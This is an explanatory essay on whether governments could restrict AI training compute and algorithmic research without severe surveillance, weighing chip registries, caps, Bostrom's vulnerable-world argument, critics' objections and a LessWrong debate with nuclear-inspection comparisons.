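# Political feasibility of restricting AI compute and algorithms, and the civil-liberties objection

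## The proposed restrictions, and what political feasibility means

Governments that want to slow artificial intelligence (AI) can restrict the computing power that developers use to train AI models and the research that makes training cheaper. The mildest proposals would require large data centres to be reported, and the strictest would ban large training runs internationally. Critics object that such limits could work only by severely intruding on privacy, property or speech. In a 2026 exchange, others replied that milder controls exist and that the real obstacle is getting decision-makers to agree. The two sides often mean different things by "feasible".

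### Compute, chips and algorithmic progress

An AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train it, a developer repeatedly feeds it data, measures its errors and adjusts the numbers. Engineers call the computing power this takes "compute" and count it in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. A common rule of thumb for language models is six operations per parameter per token (a fragment of a word). Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10²⁴ FLOP. An Nvidia H100, the data-centre chip that analysts use as a standard unit for measuring compute, sustains perhaps 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, so a thousand of them would finish that training run in about 23 days and sixteen would take about four years.

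Training one of the largest models may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a cluster of only a few chips can then run the finished model (Barnett, 2026, *The Closing Window*). This difference is why most proposals target training. A finished model is a file that anyone who holds it can copy, and nobody yet knows how to prove to a suspicious rival that every copy has been deleted.

Chips are also easier to govern than the other inputs to AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares compute with data, algorithms and skilled people, and rates only compute high on all four properties it considers. Large clusters are detectable because they fill big buildings and use a lot of electricity. Sellers can withhold chips, which nobody can do with a published idea. Inspectors can count chips and check their specifications. Very few firms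 make them, with the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC producing the large majority of the most advanced AI chips on lithography machines that only ASML builds. This case for governing chips does not extend to those in phones and laptops, because Sastry and colleagues do not expect such small devices to be suitable for training the most powerful models.

A handful of companies also own most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of it at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, Epoch used financial reports and analysts' estimates to put the worldwide total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch did this without any legal powers, so a government could presumably track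 chips much more accurately, at least those that firms sell openly. Smuggled chips may not appear in such records.

A fixed limit on compute weakens with time, however, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from fewer operations. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor *g* each year, then after *t* years a run at a limit of *L* operations will produce a model that would have taken *L* × *g*ᵗ operations when the limit began. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that caps training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP, and they estimate from historical trends that *g* is about 3. After three years, their cap would allow a model that needed 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start, and sixteen chips could produce in under two months a model as capable as one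 that took them four years at the start.

The value of *g* is very uncertain. Barnett cites estimates from 3 to 60, which compound over three years to factors of 27 and 216,000. Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of average progress. A government that relies on a compute limit must therefore either keep lowering it, which means monitoring ever smaller clusters, or slow algorithmic research.

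### From reporting to bans

The mildest rule on compute is a reporting requirement. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to tell the US government where their large computing clusters were and how powerful they were. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks go further by requiring sellers of computing power to verify who their customers are, as banks must. Such checks could cover the leading developers through very few sellers, because cloud companies own virtually all of the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

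Under registration, authorities track the chips themselves. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a registry that records each chip's owner, transfers, location and declared purpose from manufacture onward, with routine audits and possible surprise inspections for hidden or diverted chips. Barnett proposes that new chips include a mechanism that lets them work only if they prove their location. Location comes first because inspectors often cannot verify what a chip is doing until they know where it is, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains.

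Unlike the measures described so far, licensing could stop a developer from training a model, because the developer must obtain permission before a run begins. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks the law could reasonably bar a developer from proceeding until a neutral third party certifies that the developer has met clear safety standards. He compares the safety case he has in mind with those for nuclear power and commercial flight.

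A cap forbids training runs above a certain size, whatever precautions the developer takes. The draft treaty's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is lower than the compute used for some well-known published models, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴. To enforce the cap, the treaty would forbid anyone to keep more than sixteen H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. An outright ban could extend to the chips themselves. Scher and colleagues considered decommissioning existing chips and the supply chain, after which a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose instead to let the chips keep running existing models.

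This ordering ranks the rules by how much they forbid, but a rule that forbids more does not necessarily require the state to watch more closely. Inspectors can confirm that a chip has no power more easily than they can confirm that a working chip is doing only permitted work. A total shutdown, economically the most costly option, might therefore involve less scrutiny of what people compute than a cap that spares ordinary uses.

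Restrictions on algorithms have a similar range. A secrecy duty would require firms to guard their training methods against leaks and theft, which would slow their rivals but not the firms themselves. Limits on publication would stop researchers from sharing certain methods openly; Scher and colleagues point to American restrictions on publishing nuclear research. Limits on research would forbid the work itself. Scher and colleagues' draft would prohibit research that advances general AI capability or undermines verification, and would enforce this through interviews with researchers, whistleblower programmes and intelligence gathering. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. They concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and Sastry and colleagues hold that privacy and freedom of thought and association rightly limit how far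 governments can control talent.

The last kind of limit is on using AI to do AI research. Barnett argues that rules aimed at human researchers become far less effective if AI systems can do the research themselves. Enforcement would then mean monitoring how people use existing models, including models on small clusters, as well as a few enormous training runs.

### The Overton window

The range of policies a politician can support is usually called the Overton window. Joseph Overton, a vice president of the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, devised it in the mid-1990s to explain what think tanks are for, and planned a brochure around it. Michigan Capitol Confidential's *Where the 'Overton Window' Came to Life* describes the design as a scale from 0 to 100 on a legal pad and a plastic strip with a hole that showed only the numbers from 30 to 60. Those numbers represented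 the policies a politician could back without fearing for re-election. According to his colleague Lehman (2009), Overton ran the scale from less free to more free so that nobody would confuse it with left and right.

His standard example was schooling. According to Russell (2006), Michigan politicians in the 1980s could propose small changes for home schooling but could not safely propose charter schools. As citizens learned about the alternatives, the window widened until politicians could advocate charter schools without losing elections.

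In the Overton window model, politicians are "more followers than they are leaders", as the Mackinac Center puts it. They mostly react to what society already accepts and seldom move the window by endorsing something outside it. Lehman calls such a shift "a rare and special case" and says social change usually comes first, then political change, then policy. (Overton left no published account, so the claim comes from his colleagues.) The popular version, that activists should demand something extreme to make a lesser demand look moderate, is a different theory. Matthew Yglesias says in Slow Boring's *The myth of the Overton Window* that there is no evidence for it.

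The main criticism of the original idea is that politicians also influence voters. Broockman and Butler (2017), in *The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes*, worked with sitting US state legislators who sent their constituents official letters with randomly assigned content. Some letters stated a position with extensive arguments and others with hardly any, and the voters who received them often disagreed with the position. In a seemingly unrelated survey, voters had often adopted the legislator's view, even when the letter offered little justification. They also did not think worse of legislators who took positions the voters had previously opposed. EGAP, a research network that summarised the experiments, cautions that the pattern might not hold for all issues, and a letter from a state legislator is very different from a national political fight with money on both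 sides. The economist Randall Holcombe goes further in *Following Their Leaders* (2023), arguing that political elites offer platforms and voters adopt them.

Laura Marsh made a separate complaint about the Overton window in The New Republic during the 2016 presidential campaign. She argued that the theory explains a handful of activists better than it explains the voters whose opinions change, and that in a polarised country each party has its own window rather than sharing a national one.

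If the Mackinac account is right, a legislator who favours a cap on training runs must wait for public opinion to shift. But Broockman and Butler's evidence suggests that the legislator might win over some voters by announcing the position, with little political harm. The window still describes fairly well what politicians believe they can safely say, but political scientists' theories of how agendas shift offer serious rival explanations of why that changes.

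### Would it work, would it intrude, would it pass?

The debate tends to conflate three questions: whether a restriction would achieve its aim, how far it would intrude on people, and whether those in power would adopt it. Scher and colleagues are fairly careful to separate them. They believe their treaty would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it today, but say the political will does not exist. They doubt that monitoring consumer computers could be done, and add that it is "not morally desirable" whether or not it would work.

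In a hypothetical case that illustrates this separation, a minister drafts a bill for a chip registry. Manufacturers and importers must register every new data-centre AI chip with its serial number, owner and address. Owners must report each sale or move within thirty days, and inspectors may visit any site with more than sixteen chips. The bill exempts phones, laptops and gaming cards.

A chip register would show the government who is in a position to train a large model, because a few big firms own most of the chips. It would not stop them from training one, since an owner could register a chip honestly and still use it for anything. It would also miss chips sold before the law took effect, and Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. If a worldwide register missed 1 per cent of 15 million H100-equivalents,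 150,000 would remain unregistered. That is more than Barnett's upper figure for training a frontier model, though the owners would first have to gather the chips in one place or link them across many.

The intrusion looks modest, since hardly any household owns such a chip. Sastry and colleagues, discussing registries of this sort, note that American businesses already report cash payments above $10,000, but they also ask how corrupt or oppressive officials could use the records. If algorithmic progress made gaming cards useful for training and the minister added them to the bill, it would cover more of the relevant hardware, but it would also give inspectors a reason to enter people's homes.

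Whether a legislature passes a bill depends on still other facts. The original bill would work as intended and bother almost nobody, but it might fail because a chip-maker employs half the town that the committee chair represents. Or it might pass because customs officers want to catch smugglers. The harsher version might pass in the weeks after a frightening accident. So a legislature might reject a registry despite evidence that it is unintrusive, and the rejection would not be evidence that the registry needs a police state.

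The answers do affect one another. Barnett lists intrusive verification as one reason states may refuse an agreement. As chips spread and algorithms improve, a regime that starts later must also monitor smaller clusters to achieve the same result.

Political feasibility is the chance that decision-makers adopt a policy and keep it, given who must agree and what they want. It overlaps with four narrower ideas. Public acceptability is whether ordinary people would tolerate the rule, which pollsters can try to measure. Buy-in is agreement from those whose consent the policy needs, such as legislators, a president, foreign governments and the firms concerned. Legality is whether the courts would let the rule stand. Unannounced visits to a data centre raise different constitutional problems from a ban on publishing a paper. Enforceability is whether the authorities can detect violations and act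 on them.

Prohibition in the United States had a firm legal basis in a constitutional amendment, and it had the support of Congress and the states. But it was poorly enforced, and in Lehman's account the social movement behind it was too weak to sustain it. Executive Order 14110 needed the support of one president, and the next one revoked it in January 2025, less than fifteen months after it was issued. An international cap would need the agreement of many more parties. Carlsmith is more hopeful about domestic rules, partly because no body has the authority over states that a government has over firms. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

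## The argument that only severe intrusion would work

Some critics of AI restrictions think that a government could not stop at registering chips or inspecting data centres. Such rules work only while dangerous AI takes an enormous amount of computing power, and the critics expect that to change. Their argument has four premises:

1. In time, people will be able to train dangerous AI on ordinary computers.
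2. Controls on large data centres will then fail.
3. To stop individuals, the state would have to watch what everyone computes.
4. Watching what everyone computes is a severe violation of liberty.

So any restriction on AI will either fail or become severe.

Premise 1 relies on chips continuing to get cheaper and algorithms more efficient. The AI researcher Togelius (2023) also doubts that size limits can last, but his reason is that nobody knows what future methods will look like. The next successful system might consist of many small models that exchange messages, run across many scattered computers, or keep its knowledge in ordinary text and spreadsheets. A limit on total training operations would still work in some of these cases, since an inspector can add up the operations of many small models in one building. It would be much less effective against training spread over thousands of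 unremarkable machines.

### Bostrom's condition for total surveillance

Later critics borrowed their picture of total surveillance from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely, unless societies leave the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably prevent individual crimes, the world cannot reliably solve problems that need coordination between states, and people have a wide range of motives, with a few willing to destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15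 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

The case for intensive surveillance depends on what he calls a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology so destructive and so easy to use that those few people make devastation extremely likely. His example is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb out of glass, metal and a battery. Once the method had spread, governments could not withdraw the materials, and punishment would not deter everyone. States would have to watch their citizens closely enough to intercept anyone who began preparing an attack.

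The danger depends heavily on how many people could build the weapon. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million cannot be deterred. Even at one in a million, the expected number of such people would be 0.01 if ten thousand people could build the weapon, but a thousand if a billion could. A police force that stopped 99 per cent of that thousand would still miss ten. Ordinary policing lets some crimes go undetected, so it would not be enough when a single success is a catastrophe.

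For this situation he imagines a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that point in all directions. AI software interprets the recordings as they arrive and sends anything suspicious to a monitoring station, where an officer can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. People may take the tag off only in places that have enough other sensors. He calculates that the system could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of world GDP if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year. He expects wide public support for it after attackers had ruined a few cities.

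Bostrom does not recommend building it. He says the paper offers no judgement on the overall balance, and *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, which criticises him, accepts that he gives one reason in favour and not a final verdict. Where the ingredients of a danger are scarce, he prefers narrower measures. For example, a few closely monitored companies could sell synthetic DNA as a service, so that their customers would not need synthesis machines. AI chips are currently closer in scarcity to DNA synthesis machines than to glass and batteries.

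He also puts AI in a different category. In a footnote, he gives a race to build superintelligent machines as an example of a Type-2a vulnerability, in which a few powerful actors have incentives to do something that endangers everyone. He thinks it is less clear that domestic surveillance would help in these cases, and says it might make matters worse.

Bostrom and the critics of AI restrictions differ most over what the surveillance is for. Bostrom thinks that halting technology in general is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe. He offers surveillance and global governance as a way to let invention continue safely. The critics think that trying to stop it would require the same surveillance. Both could be right if ordinary computers become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, but then a society that rejected AI restrictions to avoid mass surveillance might end up with it anyway.

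### Now, eventually, or only for a permanent ban

Haldar argues in *AI doomers will doom us* that universal surveillance would already be necessary, because someone could train an AGI (an AI with roughly human-level general ability) on CPUs, the general-purpose processors found in every computer. He concludes that governments would have to police all computation, end encryption and put watchdogs in every chip factory.

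Replacing AI chips with server CPUs would be hard to hide because it would take so many of them. If a server CPU does a hundredth of the work of an H100, replacing even a thousand H100s would take 100,000 CPUs, which inspectors could find about as easily as any other large data centre. A limit measured in operations covers both kinds of chip, and for now enforcing it doesn't require inspecting homes.

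Peter Thiel, the technology investor, describes the aims of compute governance in similar terms. Deseret News (2025) quotes him as saying that it means a world government to "log every single keystroke". Fortune (2026) reports that he has also cast AI safety researchers as foot soldiers of the Antichrist. In an interview in The Singju Post's *Transcript of Part II Apocalypse Now*, the interviewer read him a version of Bostrom's sentence that problems of international coordination require "effective global governance". Thiel replied that secular slogans such as "one world or none" and the religious choice between Antichrist and Armageddon are "somehow the same". In Bostrom's paper, though, that sentence comes right after he explains why perfect control within a state's borders would not solve such problems. Scher and colleagues' treaty is strict, but they reject monitoring consumer computers.

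Brian Chau also thinks the danger is immediate, but his reasons have little to do with laptops. In *No One Disagrees That AI Safety Requires Totalitarianism*, published in From the New World, he attacks a 2023 paper on regulating advanced AI. The paper identifies three problems: models develop unexpected capabilities, developers cannot easily make released models safe, and models proliferate. Chau calls all three "synonyms for freedom", by which he means that people invent things, build on others' work and share software. Yet he grants that the plan is aimed at AI and hardware companies and "doesn't include normal users", and he thinks it would work if legislators, voters and courts allowed it.

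He fears that regulators will next capture the companies and use them to censor individuals, as he believes regulators did with social media. This prediction is about officials who control a few firms. It doesn't depend on premise 1 or premise 3, so proof that laptops will never be powerful enough would not reassure him.

Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* starts from the opposite expectation, that chip rules of the kind it defends would do little to change the general balance between freedom and oppression. They would make the AI chip business more annoying to work in, moving it from about the 50th percentile of American industries to the 95th. This estimate is based on how other industries fare under regulation and is not a measurement. It does show that Chau and his opponents disagree about whether control of an industry usually turns into control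 of its customers.

An essayist using the handle thedavidsj, who claims expertise in AI workloads and a leading role in advising the US government on chip export controls, makes a more technical case in *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*. AI chips are general-purpose, unlike uranium, to which advocates of strict control often compare them. Uranium in quantity has only two main uses, bombs and electricity, and a government can control the fuel without monitoring anyone who uses the electricity. The essayist spent months looking for a way to detect only the excessively risky uses of chips while keeping nearly all the others private, and concluded that there is probably none.

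This is a good objection to rules about what people may run on their chips. It is weaker against a rule that only requires counting chips or limits how many someone may own, because an inspector can apply that rule without seeing any computation. The writer accepts some export controls and some customer checks, and calls only control of the world's compute supply "draconian."

thedavidsj's main concern is who would hold that control. Whoever ran such a regime would have great power, and might use it to create a permanent authoritarian society that could be worse than no future at all. On this view, severe controls lower the total risk only if they reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe by more than they increase the chance of permanent tyranny. For example, if controls cut the chance of catastrophe from 10 per cent to 4, they would lower the total risk if they added three percentage points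 to the chance of tyranny, but not if they added eight. The case for controls is weaker if tyranny is the worse outcome. thedavidsj gives no figures, but thinks the controls would probably add much more risk than they removed. That is a judgement about institutions, so better estimates of computing costs cannot settle it.

Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett of *The Closing Window*) came closest to the four premises in 2023, but only for an indefinite pause, meaning legal limits with no fixed end date that delay advanced AI by more than ten years compared with an unregulated market. He reasons from estimates of the human brain's computation that people could eventually train human-level AI with about 10²⁴ FLOP, which cost roughly $1 million in 2023. If a worldwide ban made computer hardware about ten times more expensive, a decade of ordinary progress might cancel the increase. He worries more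 about algorithms, because much of the progress in them comes from small experiments and published ideas. He argues that to stop this progress, the world would need unprecedented monitoring and a police force to suppress what people ordinarily regard as free speech.

He concludes that probably only a global police state could sustain a pause for more than a few decades, though he is uncertain even of that. He reaches no firm view on a brief pause. He would accept a police state if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but in 2023 he did not think the evidence came close to showing that. For the meantime, he suggested two restrictions: compulsory liability insurance for AI companies and licences to deploy powerful systems.

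These writers are easy to quote in support of one another, but evidence against one may not count against another. The size of today's training clusters is evidence against Haldar's argument but not against Matthew Barnett's, which already assumes that size and concerns the decades after the clusters stop mattering.

### What the premises leave out

The conclusion follows from the four premises only if the restriction is still in force when ordinary computers become good enough, and a temporary restriction may not be. If that point were fifteen years away, a cap on training runs that lasted five years would expire before the problem in premise 2 arose. The cap could still fail because of smuggling or a foreign rival, but enforcing it would not require police to search people's laptops.

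Matthew Barnett answers that temporary measures often last. Germany's moratorium on nuclear power after the Fukushima accident in 2011 was supposed to run for three months, but it became part of a complete phase-out. A pause on AI could also last if governments agreed to lift it only once someone had proved AI safe, since nobody knows how to prove that. Barnett also gives counterexamples, such as the biologists who stopped work on recombinant DNA in 1974 and soon resumed.

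If a pause drags on until only household surveillance would keep the ban working, legislators can either impose that surveillance or let the ban lapse, and letting it lapse would not harm liberty. The restriction would then have failed in the end, but only after whatever delay it had achieved. Critics who say that restrictions "either fail or become severe" tend to write as though severity were the likely outcome. To support that, they need evidence about how governments behave when a policy stops working.

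The word "fail" is also imprecise. Suppose hobbyists can eventually train a model as capable as today's best. By then, companies with 100,000 chips could train something far more capable, and a limit on large clusters would still hold them back. The limit is still useful if the danger comes from whichever system is most powerful, but not if the danger begins at a fixed level of capability that hobbyists have reached.

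Another weakness is that Premise 1 assumes research will continue. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, from If Anyone Builds It, which advocates a ban on superintelligence, argues that a ban today would not have to be very invasive because a leading AI still takes a huge number of specialised chips. A consumer laptop might be enough in ten years, but only if humanity allows chips and algorithms to keep improving. Bostrom's hypothesis is also conditional on technological development continuing, and *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* questions whether anyone has to accept that condition.

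The same advocates acknowledge that the alternative has drawbacks. In If Anyone Builds It's *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips*, they accept that individuals could own no more than about eight unmonitored H100s, and they want a ban on research as well. Nine of those chips would cost at least $270,000, so the ownership limit would affect few people. They also say that the need for enormous computing power "won't last forever", which they take as a reason to act while the rules can still be light. Matthew Barnett agrees that the need won't last, but sees this as a reason not to begin an indefinite pause.

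Under a research ban, the state would have to watch the small number of people with the relevant skills instead of everyone with a computer. But officials would be monitoring the exchange of ideas, which many people will mind more than an inspection of hardware. So the critics can fairly say that an indefinite restriction must intrude on some people, but unless the research ban fails too, they have not shown that it must intrude on everyone.

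### If one laptop were suddenly enough

A sudden discovery is the hardest case for those who reject the argument. While chip controls were working well, a researcher could publish a method that lets a laptop train, in a month, a dangerous model that used to take 10²⁴ FLOP. At 10¹³ operations a second, the laptop would have needed about 3,200 years with the old method, so the new one would have to cut the work by a factor of nearly 40,000. The transformer's gain was a factor of 7.2, so this would be equivalent to more than five such gains compounded at once. Such a discovery is improbable, but hard to rule out given that the human brain runs on about 12 watts.

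After publication, the chip register would still be accurate but almost useless, because people could train the model on ordinary computers. Deleting the paper would achieve little, because other people would have copies. If the government had learned of the method first and tried to keep it secret, it would have faced the problem Bostrom describes with his glass-and-battery bomb. If the authorities close the physics departments, physicists wonder why, and some of them work it out. Scientists abroad discover it independently. Manufacturers could start selling laptops that block unapproved training software, but hundreds of millions of old ones would keep working for years. The state would have to monitor or confiscate ordinary computers, or accept that some people will build the model. In this case the critics are right that restriction either fails or becomes severe.

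The harm from accepting some failures depends on the model. If it is dangerous mainly in the hands of people who want mass death, few people would misuse it, and better defences might contain many of their attacks. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* favours such resilience over restriction, but acknowledges that governments have been reluctant to invest in it. If the model is dangerous because its maker cannot control it, a careless hobbyist could cause harm without intending to. The threat of prison would deter many hobbyists, who, unlike Bostrom's fanatics, have something to lose. But it would not deter all of them, and one hobbyist with a sufficiently powerful system might do unacceptable harm.

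The possibility of such a discovery is also a problem for the critics. Bostrom points out that a reliable surveillance system would take many years to build, while the warning might come only hours or days ahead. Anyone who thought the discovery likely would have a reason to build the system now and leave it switched off. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and admits that it carries a risk even if nobody intends to use the system. The other way to prepare is to slow the research that could lead to the discovery, which is one of the restrictions the critics oppose. Leaving AI unregulated would not avoid the choice, because the industry could still make the discovery, perhaps sooner. Capping compute without limiting research might also bring it forward, since everyone under the cap would have more to gain from an efficient method.

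## The argument that lighter controls would suffice and politics is the obstacle

In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Adam Scholl, a researcher at Missing Measures, agreed with the critics that someone could probably train a superintelligence on a laptop in principle, and complained that discussions of halting AI often leave this out. He wants AI restricted anyway. He argued that training currently wastes so much computing power that governments can leave laptops alone for now. He suggested that bans on AI data centres or powerful chips might slow AI seriously while intruding about as little as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons.

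He expects such controls to delay superintelligence by years or perhaps a few decades, which researchers could spend working out how to survive it. Preventing it for centuries would probably mean screening what happens on every laptop, and he doubts anyone will find an acceptable way to do that in time. Unlike Matthew Barnett, who made a similar forecast, he sees this as a reason to act while the controls can still be light.

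### A route that avoids household surveillance

The main reply to Scholl's post is almost certainly by Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, since another participant, Nick Tarleton, names him when responding to it. Habryka disputes that humanity must eventually choose between universal surveillance and superintelligence. He argues that if better algorithms or faster chips were a few years from making consumer hardware dangerous, governments could stop the algorithm research or stop manufacturers from improving chips. Engineers could use the decades gained to design computers that block dangerous training but keep everything else their owners do private.

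Habryka thinks this could hold for more than a century. Another participant thought ten to fifteen years more likely, but that estimate assumes algorithms keep improving, which Habryka proposes to stop. He agrees with the critics that only drastic measures will be left once someone can train a superintelligence on an ordinary 2026 laptop, but he denies that a society needs drastic measures to avoid reaching that point.

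Halting chip progress would be fairly easy to reconcile with civil liberties, because very few factories make the most advanced chips and inspectors wouldn't need to search homes. The obstacle would be almost entirely political, since every industry that relies on faster chips would lose out and several governments would have to agree. The obstacle to the privacy-preserving computer is technical. Politicians might welcome it, but nobody has built one, and thedavidsj looked for such a mechanism without finding one. That failure is not decisive, because Habryka allows decades for the invention. If nobody ever invented it, governments would have to keep both algorithms and chips frozen indefinitely.

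Habryka repeatedly says that governments can "just" take these steps. One participant objected that they can't "just" get a data-centre ban, and asked why the other bans would be easier. Habryka replied that he was judging policies by how much privacy and control they take away, not by how readily decision-makers would agree to them. He is "quite uncertain" which policies will enter the Overton window, but fairly sure that a lack of options that respect civil liberties "will not actually be the reason this fails".

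This answers the charge of naivety by narrowing the claim. Showing that a mild policy exists is easier than showing that successive governments would keep it for decades. Habryka's test of economic cost is also modest, since the measures should only leave people no worse off than if nobody had ever built the chips. A government could pass that test and still lose the next election if it shut down chips its citizens already relied on.

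### Who would carry on after a ban

Habryka is about 85 per cent confident that curbing industrial-scale investment would be enough. He thinks that superintelligence will need such investment at some point in the coming decades, and that independent researchers won't build it soon without that investment.

The cost of large experiments gives this some support. In another LessWrong discussion, about Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed moratorium on new data centres, Habryka guessed that about half of algorithmic progress depends on growing hardware, so a freeze would slow overall progress to roughly a quarter of its speed. Another participant tested this in the AI Futures Model, which projects when AI will automate programming and research. With no growth in compute after the start of 2027, the projected date for automated programming moved from 2030 to 2039. When the freeze began two years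 later, the date moved only to March 2031. These dates are rough because the model relies partly on interviews and surveys, but they suggest that a freeze would delay automation much less if governments waited.

Tarleton doubts that independent research would stay small. He argues that very few people want to improve nuclear weapons on their own, but many more would want to work on AI algorithms if governments closed the institutional programmes, and stopping them would require restricting speech more. He also puts a higher probability than Habryka does on someone finding a much more efficient approach through theory alone.

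He identifies an assumption that explains much of the disagreement. Habryka assumes researchers would need expensive experiments to find a method that works on a single PC, whereas Scholl expects they could find it without them. If Habryka is right, a government can prevent the discovery by controlling those experiments; otherwise it would have to control what people work out on paper or on their own machines. Nobody knows enough about the method to say who is right.

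Habryka's figure implies about a one-in-seven chance that curbing industry is not enough. He accepts that a sudden breakthrough in training efficiency could happen, and says it might be worth giving up substantial civil liberties as insurance. He might advocate that after governments had taken basic precautions for the case he thinks more likely, in which no enormous breakthrough comes. His argument therefore allows for severe measures, but puts them later and makes them depend on a risk he considers fairly small.

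Tarleton's other objection is to code signing, which would make a chip run only software with an approved cryptographic signature. Habryka proposed it for AI chips that cost more than $1,000, and thought it would intrude little because phones and game consoles already work this way. Tarleton thought it drastically more invasive than nuclear rules, which bind reactor operators and people who handle uranium, because it would limit what far more people could run. He added that the law doesn't require phone-makers to lock their phones, and that people who dislike the locks can easily buy an unrestricted computer. But he conceded that if general-purpose processors stayed unrestricted and only a few chip-makers had to comply, he could see calling the rule no more invasive. Habryka's threshold would cover an H100, which costs around $30,000 or more, but it would also cover the best gaming cards,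 so the rule could affect home users unless it exempted those cards.

### What the IAEA inspects

In his comparison, Habryka attributes powers to the IAEA that it does not have. He wrote that the agency has heavily curtailed research into cheaper nuclear weapons and drastically curtailed the building of nuclear power. Under its statute, which took effect in 1957, the agency's role is instead to encourage and assist nuclear research for peaceful uses.

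Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency mainly track nuclear material. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, member countries without nuclear weapons promise not to make them and accept inspection of the nuclear material in all their peaceful activities. Inspectors visit reactors and enrichment plants, check stocks against the operators' records, and use seals and cameras to detect tampering between visits. They aim to notice in time if a country diverts roughly enough material for one bomb, which the agency sets at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The treaty does not require the United States, Russia, China, Britain or France to open their weapons laboratories, and research there has continued.

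The agency does ask about some research. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared sites. In 1997 the agency adopted a model Additional Protocol with wider powers. Countries that accept it must declare certain research and development on the nuclear fuel cycle even when it uses no nuclear material, but they do not have to declare theoretical or basic scientific research.

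Most limits on what individual scientists may do or publish come from national law. The US Atomic Energy Act treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment someone produces it, even if that person has never worked for the government. Export laws restrict the transfer of nuclear technology to foreigners.

One participant in the thread raised laser enrichment, which uses lasers to separate the uranium isotope needed for bombs. He believed, with low confidence, that basic research on it is legal everywhere, even though the research might one day let someone enrich uranium in a basement with ordinary parts. His former PhD adviser wrote a book in the 1980s that devoted a chapter to such techniques without mentioning the danger. He expected the authorities to step in only when someone was explicitly developing a system to enrich kilograms of uranium. The US Department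 of Energy intervened in private work of that kind in 2001, when it classified details of a laser process that the Australian company Silex had developed.

Habryka agreed and said that in AI, officials would leave people in neighbouring areas of computer science alone but visit anyone who tried to release a paper that doubled training efficiency. He thought this would prevent most large-scale investment in such research, at least within one country. Another participant expected such enforcement to hold back visible products and final-stage engineering much more than the core ideas behind AGI. Habryka thought they probably differed because they disagreed about whether the learning methods of 2026 have much to do with AGI.

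The visit Habryka describes resembles American secrecy law more than anything the IAEA does. His IAEA comparison works better for hardware, because inspectors can count chips in data centres much as they count uranium, and hardly any households own either. *Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized*, a commentary in From the New World, makes the same distinction. It accepts that hardware limits are by far the most feasible to impose without overriding individual rights, but says that limits on software or publishing would require extensive surveillance of engineers and researchers.

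Nuclear controls also have a fallback. If someone invented a way to enrich uranium in a basement, governments could still guard the unenriched uranium, as the participant who raised the example pointed out. AI controls would have no comparable fallback if someone invented a way to train advanced models on a laptop, because governments would have to guard laptops, which are already widely owned.

### Stigma in place of policing

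Habryka thinks few people try to design better nuclear weapons largely because of stigma, the widespread moral disapproval that keeps people and money away without any policing. That stigma has deterred private citizens more than states. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and their laboratories still recruit physicists to work on them.

Disapproval of banned research reduces the need for policing because fewer people break the rule and more colleagues report those who do. Suppose that 20,000 people have the skills for a banned kind of AI research, in line with Scher and colleagues' estimate. If 1 per cent would continue despite the ban, the authorities have 200 people to find, most of whom have colleagues who would report them. If 30 per cent would continue, the authorities have 6,000 to find, and many of their colleagues would cover for them. A small inspectorate might be able to enforce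 the law in the first case, but in the second the police would want phone taps and informers.

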